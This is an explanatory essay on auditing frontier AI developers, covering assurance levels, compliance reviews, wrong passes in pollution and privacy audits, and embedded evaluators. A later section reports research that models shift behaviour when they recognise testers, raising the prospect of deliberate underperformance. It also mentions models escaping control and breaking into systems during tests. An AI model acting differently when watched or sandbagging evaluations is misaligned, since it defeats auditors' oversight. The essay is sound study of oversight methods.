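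Suppose the auditor sends 10,000 random attacks and the classifiers block them all. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which still allows some 300 failures in a million uses. There may be no failures at all, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need to send three million attacks and see every one blocked. Whether 300 failures are tolerable depends on what fails, since late reviews might be a nuisance but usable answers about weapons could be a disaster.

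Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use and each one is an independent random draw. An auditor may learn little more from 10,000 rewordings of 100 basic attacks than from 100 tests, for which the bound is 3%. Real attackers also learn from their failures and try something new. Auditors often pick the cases that look most suspicious, such as changes made in the week before a launch. This is a good way to find violations, but the auditor cannot use the results to estimate how common they are.

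### From findings to an opinion

Suppose the auditor checks all 40 classifier changes and finds two without a test. One corrected a spelling mistake in the message that blocked users see. The other raised the score at which the classifier blocks a reply, so it now blocks fewer replies. Only the second seems material, meaning important enough to affect what a reasonable reader concludes about the promise. Financial auditors often set a numerical threshold for materiality, such as a share of profit. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on which changes to an AI system are material, so the auditor has to use judgement and explain it.

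The auditor could now run the missing test. If the classifier did as well as the initial version, the developer kept its promise about robustness even though a control failed. If the developer had also promised in its framework to test before every change, it would still have broken that promise, even if the later result was good.

The developer then sees a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors and add evidence, but would put its responses on record so that oversight does not turn into private negotiation. In the final opinion, the auditor usually finds that the developer complied in all material respects, complied except in stated areas, or did not comply. An auditor without enough evidence can decline to give an opinion. If the developer withheld its list of exemptions without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to count the refusal against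 it. In Illinois, the auditor will have to express its conclusion as a statement on whether the developer "substantially complied".

Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to state its scope and any exclusions, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. They would also tie the certificate to conditions, such as the model version and safety settings the auditor examined, and have it lapse or drop to a lower grade when those change materially. Otherwise a customer might rely on an opinion about classifiers that the developer has since replaced.

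### Levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries distinguish reasonable from limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that, in their opinion, the company complied in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work, often relying on interviews and on comparing documents, and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply. A casual reader could take this second statement to mean that the company complied, even though the auditor may have looked at very little.

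Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Access accumulates from one level to the next.

| Level | Usual length | Access and evidence | What the auditor may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Ability to query several versions of one system and switch its safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
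| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision records and past incidents; interviews across the company; repeats of some internal tests | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
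| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At the invented developer, an AAL-1 auditor could attack the classifiers directly but would largely rely on the company's claim that staff had tested each change. An AAL-2 auditor could pull the release records and repeat some of the tests. An AAL-3 auditor's monitoring should detect a relaxed setting soon after the change. An AAL-4 auditor would also look for a hidden copy of the model running without any classifiers.

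Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They acknowledge that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. This group could be defined as companies that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but suggested that AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

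The estimated cost of an audit is $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels, all "with very high uncertainty". An AAL-2 audit would cost about as much as the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first violation, so a developer that thought only about money might see little reason to pay for one.

### Compliance reviews of frontier AI frameworks

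Homewood and colleagues find the same split between technical and assurance expertise that Desai described. They rate the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) highly on compliance work and on handling confidential information, but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared in 2025. Law firms are good at investigations. Legal privilege may protect their findings from disclosure, which could appeal more to the company than to the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company wanting both kinds of expertise could hire a Big Four firm that subcontracts to an evaluation firm.

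They offer three packages. In the minimalist one, an accounting firm works from structural evidence and grades the framework as written. The reviewer could learn who is responsible for the invented developer's classifiers, but probably not whether anybody tested them. The company delays nothing if the reviewer finds a breach. It announces that a review took place but need not publish the result, so outsiders would learn almost nothing.

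In the middle package, the accounting firm works with an evaluation firm on a review every 12 months, which adds procedural evidence, staff interviews and a short list of controls. The company publishes the overall result and gives a summary to customers, industry bodies and governments. It also delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive package has several specialist subcontractors, all four tiers of evidence, a detailed set of controls and a public summary. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages for their first review.

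Staff may behave better when they know an annual review is coming, which weakens the review. A review before each major release would encourage good behaviour when it is most useful, but companies are likely to resist it because it could delay the launch.

Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews are expensive in fees, staff time and legal work, and that smaller developers may not be able to afford them. Reviewers can also leak secrets. They cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties of all kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reading rooms, background checks and records of which files each reviewer opened would reduce the danger. A review showing that a company knew of a hazard and did nothing could also support a negligence claim. But Homewood and colleagues also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and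 sometimes tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior management.

### Published reviews

In its current policy, Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review about once a year of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The reviewer is to examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For the classifiers, the reviewer would presumably check whether the company followed its process, not how many attacks got through.

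Anthropic had committed to outside compliance reviews by May 2025, but its log of updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, lists none. No other developer appears to have published one either. AIWI mentions an "RSP review with METR" in which Anthropic informally gave some information about the use of its whistleblowing system. An outside review of some kind may therefore have happened, but AIWI reports no findings on compliance. METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic risk report, but it judged the company's reasoning about risk, not its compliance.

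The closest thing to a published compliance review is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own first year under the policy. The company found four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in an autonomy test without updating the policy, though an ambiguous clause may have required an update. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Tests in one area were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy called for.

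Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. An outside auditor might well have agreed about the three days, but the missing techniques deserved closer attention, because a model can look safer than it is when testers don't push it to its limits. Anthropic began tracking gaps in its testing, which should improve compliance. It also extended the deadline from three months to six. It said that rushing makes tests worse, which may be true, but the longer deadline is also easier to meet.

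### Internal audit

An outside auditor who visits once a year sees most decisions long after the company made them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three releases between annual audits. An internal audit team can examine a release while staff still have time to fix problems. It can also examine unreleased models that only employees use, which outside assurance mostly does not cover. Because the team works inside the company, it can see sensitive files with less risk of a leak.

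In this sense of internal audit, the head of internal audit proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, the board approves it, and the team reports its findings to the board. This is more than a product team checking its own work. Gomez and colleagues divide the subject matter into models, the systems around them, and governance. An internal auditor of the invented developer might test whether the classifiers block attacks, whether the logs record when someone switches the classifiers off, and whether anyone has the power to stop a launch when a test fails. Findings about models go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new methods, and they cost the most to produce because few people have the skills to test for those methods. Findings about governance last longer but provide less information about what a model can do.

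In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with frontier AI frameworks, so internal audit could fill that gap. It could also make an outside review cheaper by finding and fixing problems beforehand. But internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

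An internal audit's independence depends on who the auditors answer to. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not specify in that clause who will conduct them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and receives reports of possible breaches. If that officer's staff conducted the reviews, they would be checking their own boss's decisions.

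## When an audit passes a developer that did not conform

A wrong pass is an audit verdict that a developer conformed when it did not. Suppose the invented developer relaxed its classifier without running the test it had promised. The auditor looked only at the team's file of completed tests and reported that the company had complied in all material respects. That verdict is a wrong pass even if nobody is harmed. The model that kept lonely users in conversation is a different case, because it caused harm even though the developer did what its framework required, and the auditor was right to pass the developer.

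Better auditing would have caught the missing test, but it would not have helped the lonely users, because even a flawless auditor would have checked the company against the same rules. Helping those users would have required changing the rules.

Wrong passes also make correct passes less informative. Suppose 30 developers in 100 do not conform, and auditors never fail a developer that conforms. If auditors catch 80% of the nonconforming developers, they pass 76 developers, of which 6 (about 8%) do not conform. If they catch only 20%, they pass 94, of which 24 (about 26%) do not conform. In the second case, a customer who already assumed a 30% risk learns very little from the certificate.

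Nobody knows how often audits of AI developers catch those that did not conform. To estimate this, someone would have to independently check the same companies again soon after the audit. Four economists did this for polluting factories in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants in the experiment hired private audit firms, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules already limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

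Plants shopped around for cheap audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the average price was below the cost of a proper audit at most plants, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

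- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

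The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end, technicians re-measured a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked less suspicious than a long run of excellent results might have. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. This suggests that the incentives mattered more than individual auditors' honesty.

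Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. Where a regulator seldom acts on bad reports, more truthful auditors might change companies' behaviour much less.

Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors. One difference is that a technician can re-test the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar reading, while an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. Re-checking an AI audit would therefore require a saved copy of the model,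 its settings and the logs. With these, a second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests fairly easily.

### What AI regimes have taken from it

AI regimes have adopted almost none of the Gujarat reforms. Under the Illinois law, the White House accord and New York City's Local Law 144, companies still arrange their own audits.

Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the audit's results, which stops a developer from paying extra for a pass. The ban could also rule out accuracy pay if a court treats an auditor's bonus for matching a re-check as such a fee.

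Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could carry out re-checks like those in Gujarat, but it would need access to the developer's confidential files as well as the auditor's.

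Anthropic has proposed federal rules that would come closer still. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping". Much would depend on who assigned the evaluators. If a public body drew names at random, the system would reproduce the first Gujarat reform, but if developers picked a highly rated firm from a list, much of the old incentive would remain.

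### Facebook's privacy assessments

An auditor can also wrongly pass a company by applying criteria that are too easy to meet. Facebook settled privacy charges with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the resulting 2012 order required it to run a comprehensive privacy programme for 20 years. Every two years an independent professional, whom Facebook paid and the FTC approved, had to certify that the privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC.

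While the order was in force, an academic named Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the quiz gathered data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, against Facebook's policies. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper article in December 2015. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the users affected, and the affair became a public scandal only in March 2018.

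PwC's assessment covering February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls had operated effectively throughout. By the end of that period, Facebook had known about the transfer of user data to Cambridge Analytica for more than a year.

The order required Facebook to have a programme suited to its size and activities, but did not list the controls the programme had to include. Facebook therefore described its own programme, and PwC examined management's assertion about it against criteria specific to the company. This was a sensible way to regulate a business that kept changing, for the reasons Coglianese and Lazer give, but it let Facebook decide much of what PwC would test. A company might, for example, list a control requiring every app developer to accept the data policy, and an assessor could confirm that every developer had accepted it. Making sure that developers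 follow the policy is a separate control, and the assessor may never test it if the company leaves it off the list.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order in several ways, including by relying on developers' agreement to its terms without screening them first, and by enforcing those terms unevenly, partly according to how much a developer was worth to it. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle without admitting the allegations, and the settlement did not establish whether it had violated the order. If the FTC was right, PwC should not have passed Facebook's programme, but if the programme did meet the order, PwC was right to pass it and the order was too weak to prevent the transfer.

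PwC had noticed a related weakness earlier. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the firm's 2013 assessment found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether two device makers followed its rules on user data. That passage was blacked out in the FTC's public copy, so readers saw the favourable verdict without a finding that might have made them doubt it.

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook addressed the problem of criteria fairly directly. It requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and not to rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can also remove an assessor. However, Facebook still pays the assessor, who is not randomly assigned.

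### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it possible to compare an auditor's view with a regulator's on the same legal duty. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The European Commission receives the reports and can investigate the platforms itself.

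The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An audit firm may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still selects and pays the firm, and auditors draw partly on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance.

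Several of the first overall opinions, published in late 2024, were negative, so these auditors were evidently willing to criticise a paying client on at least some points. But failing one minor duty can be enough for an overall fail, which makes that result weak evidence of whether the auditor found the problems that later worried the Commission. A useful comparison has to match the auditor's conclusion on each duty with the Commission's concerns about that duty.

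The Commission's first fine under the Act shows why even that comparison needs care. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaching three duties. X sold its blue "verified" tick to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, which the Commission judged deceptive. X also kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. An auditor could establish how X sold the tick and still disagree with the Commission about whether the design deceived users. Better evidence would not settle that disagreement, because it would be about what the law means. Missing advertisements are easier to check for, because an auditor can search the archive for a sample of advertisements known to have run.

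The Commission announced its preliminary view on all three duties in July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, so an auditor who later marked X down on those points might simply have been following the regulator. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also breached the duty to give researchers access to data. The companies had a chance to reply, so a positive audit conclusion on the same duty would not be proven wrong until a final decision confirmed the breach. Auditors may also decline to give a conclusion if they explain why, and those cases should not be counted as either right or wrong.

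### Putting evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies permanently, rather than visit as Facebook's assessor and the Gujarat auditors did. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up, and for letting outsiders verify any promise to do so. Each leading company would give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and cited as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

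The case for the proposal is that companies can leave things out of their own reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

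Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". Interviewed for Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Chiodo agreed that auditors need to talk to people, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none. But he expected auditors with a badge and a desk to go to Friday drinks, make friends and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

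Chiodo and Edwards also objected to redaction. Amodei reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Edwards expected decisions about redaction to be political and commercial.

The evaluators that Amodei had in mind were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, whereas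 a bank cannot shut out its supervisor.

METR's work at Anthropic since then partly tests these objections. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR staff also worked at Anthropic from August to late October on a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of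 its models. This removes the fee that corrupted the Gujarat audits, but somebody else has to cover the costs, and METR still depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

By November, METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of mid-July were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, before the longer stay, METR had said that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about risk. A fully captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish either criticism. Still, nobody knows what evaluators who didn't know the staff would have concluded from the same files, and an eleven-week stay is weak evidence of how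 friendships formed over five years would affect an evaluator's judgment. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second group re-examine a sample of their work.

The objection to redaction has held up better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, so an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two motivated the removal.

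METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, unlike the readers of Facebook's 2013 assessment. Redaction is not always this heavy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that no undisclosed redaction had mattered to its conclusions. The terms also vary between projects. When METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 that summer, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

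*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, adding that this was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible as written, so an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published an estimate would have passed it. Only someone who had read both versions could see how close the company's estimate was to two.

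These reports judged risk and the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, so they do not show how embedded evaluators would perform at compliance work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather see the evidence published than have the public rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. This concern applies most to promises like "the risk is low", but an embedded auditor can verify that a test took place before a launch without new science.

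A law could fix the weakness that Gyges identifies in METR's authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that legislation include embedded evaluators. Such a law could stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access after a bad report. It could also require that a regulator receive an unredacted copy and decide whether the company had redacted too much.

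### When the model recognises the tester

An honest auditor with full access could still wrongly pass a developer if the model behaves differently during the audit. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models adjust their behaviour somewhat according to who they appear to be talking to. In practice, a model can easily pick up clues about who the user is. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text that the model reads.

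Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For every identity, Claude had to predict its own conduct in the same ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving the same hard problems, grade the same answers, and respond to the same borderline harmful requests.

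The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, famous AI people led Claude to report 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confidence that it could solve a problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. Outright refusals hardly changed on average. The researchers put the odds of such shifts happening by chance below one in a thousand.

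Some individuals had much larger effects. Claude's confidence in its own conduct was 5 points lower with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character at Anthropic. It was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and gave her substantive help more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more suspicious and gave less help. An auditor therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount, since one tester's name might make a model look safer and another's more dangerous.

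The effect also appears in models other than Claude. Across 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The effect is getting harder for auditors to spot in a model's written reasoning. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning traces, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%, though their behaviour still shifted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

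Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these shifts, but they worry about what could follow, such as a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises an evaluator. For now, the finding casts modest doubt on any test in which the model can see who the auditor is. It may be particularly relevant to embedded evaluators, because many models also responded, though less strongly, to an unknown person with an Anthropic address. An evaluator who tests models through a company account could therefore see slightly different behaviour than a customer would.

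Chiodo proposes sampling the model when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not let anyone anticipate new problems. The Transluce experiment suggests an easier precaution for a compliance audit. The auditor of the invented developer could send the same attacks from the audit firm's account and from several ordinary-looking customer accounts, then compare the results. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should base the audit opinion on the customer-account results and report the gap.

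## Does passing an audit show that a system is safe?

An auditor could avoid all of these errors, and a hospital choosing an AI model would still not know whether the model was safe. Anyone who treats a pass as proof of safety relies on a chain of premises, usually without spelling them out:

1. The developer passed, so it conforms to the written standard.
2. Since it conforms, the controls listed in the standard are operating.
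3. Those controls work against the hazards listed in the standard.
4. The listed hazards make up most of the risk.

If all four premises hold, the system is supposed to be safe. Better auditing can strengthen the first two, and better testing the third. The fourth concerns how well the standard matches the world, which an auditor cannot learn by comparing a company with the standard.

### From a pass to working controls

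The first premise fails when an auditor gives a wrong pass, which reforms like those in Gujarat can make rarer.

The second premise fails when a control stops working and nobody notices. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a discussion of that report for people in cybersecurity, highlights an eleven-month classifier gap that the company had not noticed earlier. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its past rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon. A company that doesn't know about such a gap will tell its auditor in good faith that the control is running. An auditor who relied on interviews would believe it, but one who sent test attacks to the live system might find the gap.

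Controls can also run exactly as written and do little good. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers reviewed line by line three documents that companies use to govern AI: the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, a British data protection toolkit, and an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. They marked every recommendation that could weaken security if a company followed it as written, and four industry experts checked the results. They found 136 such concerns. By their scoring, the NIST framework does not address 69% of the risks they identified.

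That percentage is a share of the problems the researchers found, so it does not measure how much of the total risk remains. They scored the likelihood and severity of each problem by judgement, though they agreed closely on which problems existed. They concede that none of the three documents was mainly a security standard, but many organisations use them that way, and an organisation that followed every line could still be open to attack.

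A compliance auditor often leaves this third premise untested, because the auditor's job is to check whether the control exists and runs. Others can test it, because once a standard names biological weapons as a hazard, testers know what to ask the model and which experts to hire.

Nobody can write a test for an item missing from the list. An auditor of the invented developer could have full access, unlimited time and the tamper-evident logs of AAL-4, and the audit opinion would still cover only what the standard names. Developers sometimes state the fourth premise openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as eight claims. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of enough of the ways harm could happen. The report discusses this claim in about two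 pages. Anthropic deserves credit for stating the premise, since most safety claims leave it out, and nobody can write much about hazards they haven't thought of. A compliance auditor could confirm that the report contains this discussion, but not that the claim is true.

### Why a standard misses a harm

An unanticipated harm is a type of harm that the written standard did not name or include a test for at the time of the audit. A standard can miss a harm for four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

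Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such cases are hard to identify, because after almost any disaster somebody finds an old paper or forum post that predicted something similar. If the harm was unforeseeable, better-drafted rules would not have helped. The developer can only notice the harm quickly and limit the damage.

More often, someone foresaw the harm but the standard omitted it. A psychologist might have warned years ago that chatbots would draw lonely people away from their friends, but the invented developer's staff might never have read the warning or might have thought it too minor for a framework about weapons. Standards also lag behind events. Ziosi and co-authors observe that risks which were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 in 2025 are now documented, including models getting into external databases without permission. A list of hazards can even omit safety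 work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. If drafters tried to include every published warning, developers would spend most of their time on hazards that never materialise.

Drafters also exclude some harms on purpose. They may think that another law covers the harm or that no developer could fairly be held responsible for it, or they may have needed votes to pass the rules. More research into hazards would not change these exclusions, because the drafters already knew about the harms and made a political choice to leave them out.

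Finally, a standard can include the hazard but measure it badly. If the invented developer tests for biological weapons with questions that measure general microbiology, a dangerous model can get a reassuring score. A customer may then be worse off than if the standard had omitted the hazard, because its presence on the certificate makes it look as if someone has dealt with it.

### Catastrophic risk in the Illinois law

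All four reasons apply to the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor checks the developer's frontier AI framework, but Section 10 requires that framework to cover only risks that meet the definition of "catastrophic risks", though the developer may promise more.

As the Illinois General Assembly defined it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

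- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The word "foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could have foreseen, which is fair to developers because they can't plan for them. But the Act does not define the word, and a risk that seems foreseeable to a specialist in AI deception may seem far-fetched to a judge.

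The requirement of a single incident excludes harms that build up slowly. Suppose a model talks 20,000 people out of $100,000 each, in separate conversations over a year. Together they lose $2 billion, but no single conversation comes near the threshold, so the scam counts only if a court treats all the conversations as one incident. The harm to the lonely users doesn't count either, because the model did none of the three things on the list.

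Some large accidents probably fall outside too. Suppose a model that manages drug deliveries for a chain of hospitals makes a scheduling error and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but the model has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control. Murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind, which would be hard to find in a scheduling error. The developer could have no plan for this kind of failure and still comply with Section 10.

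The legislature explicitly excluded other risks from the definition. A developer need not plan for risks from information that is publicly available in "a substantially similar form", from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination of a model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information makes sense when a model repeats a textbook, but is less convincing when it collects 50 scattered facts and puts them in the right order. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the result is substantially similar to its sources.

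There are good reasons for a narrow definition: an auditor can check a short list properly, other laws already cover fraud and medical negligence, and a duty to prevent every harm would be too vague to enforce. But a hospital that reads "substantially complied" in an Illinois audit report should take it to mean that the developer mostly followed its plan for a few kinds of very large disaster. The hospital can infer little from that about drug deliveries.

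### A threshold that capable models can slip under

The Act's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations is a proxy for dangerous capability. Its advantage is that a developer can count operations before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is quickly becoming less reliable. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

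Illinois counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total, but this probably doesn't bring any of these models back into scope. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include that later training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶.

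One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue would then subject it to the audit requirement. But the framework only has to apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the transparency reports likewise cover frontier models. An auditor could therefore examine Anthropic every year and correctly pass it while several of its most widely used models were not covered by the framework. Customers would struggle to find out which ones, because developers usually keep their computing figures secret.

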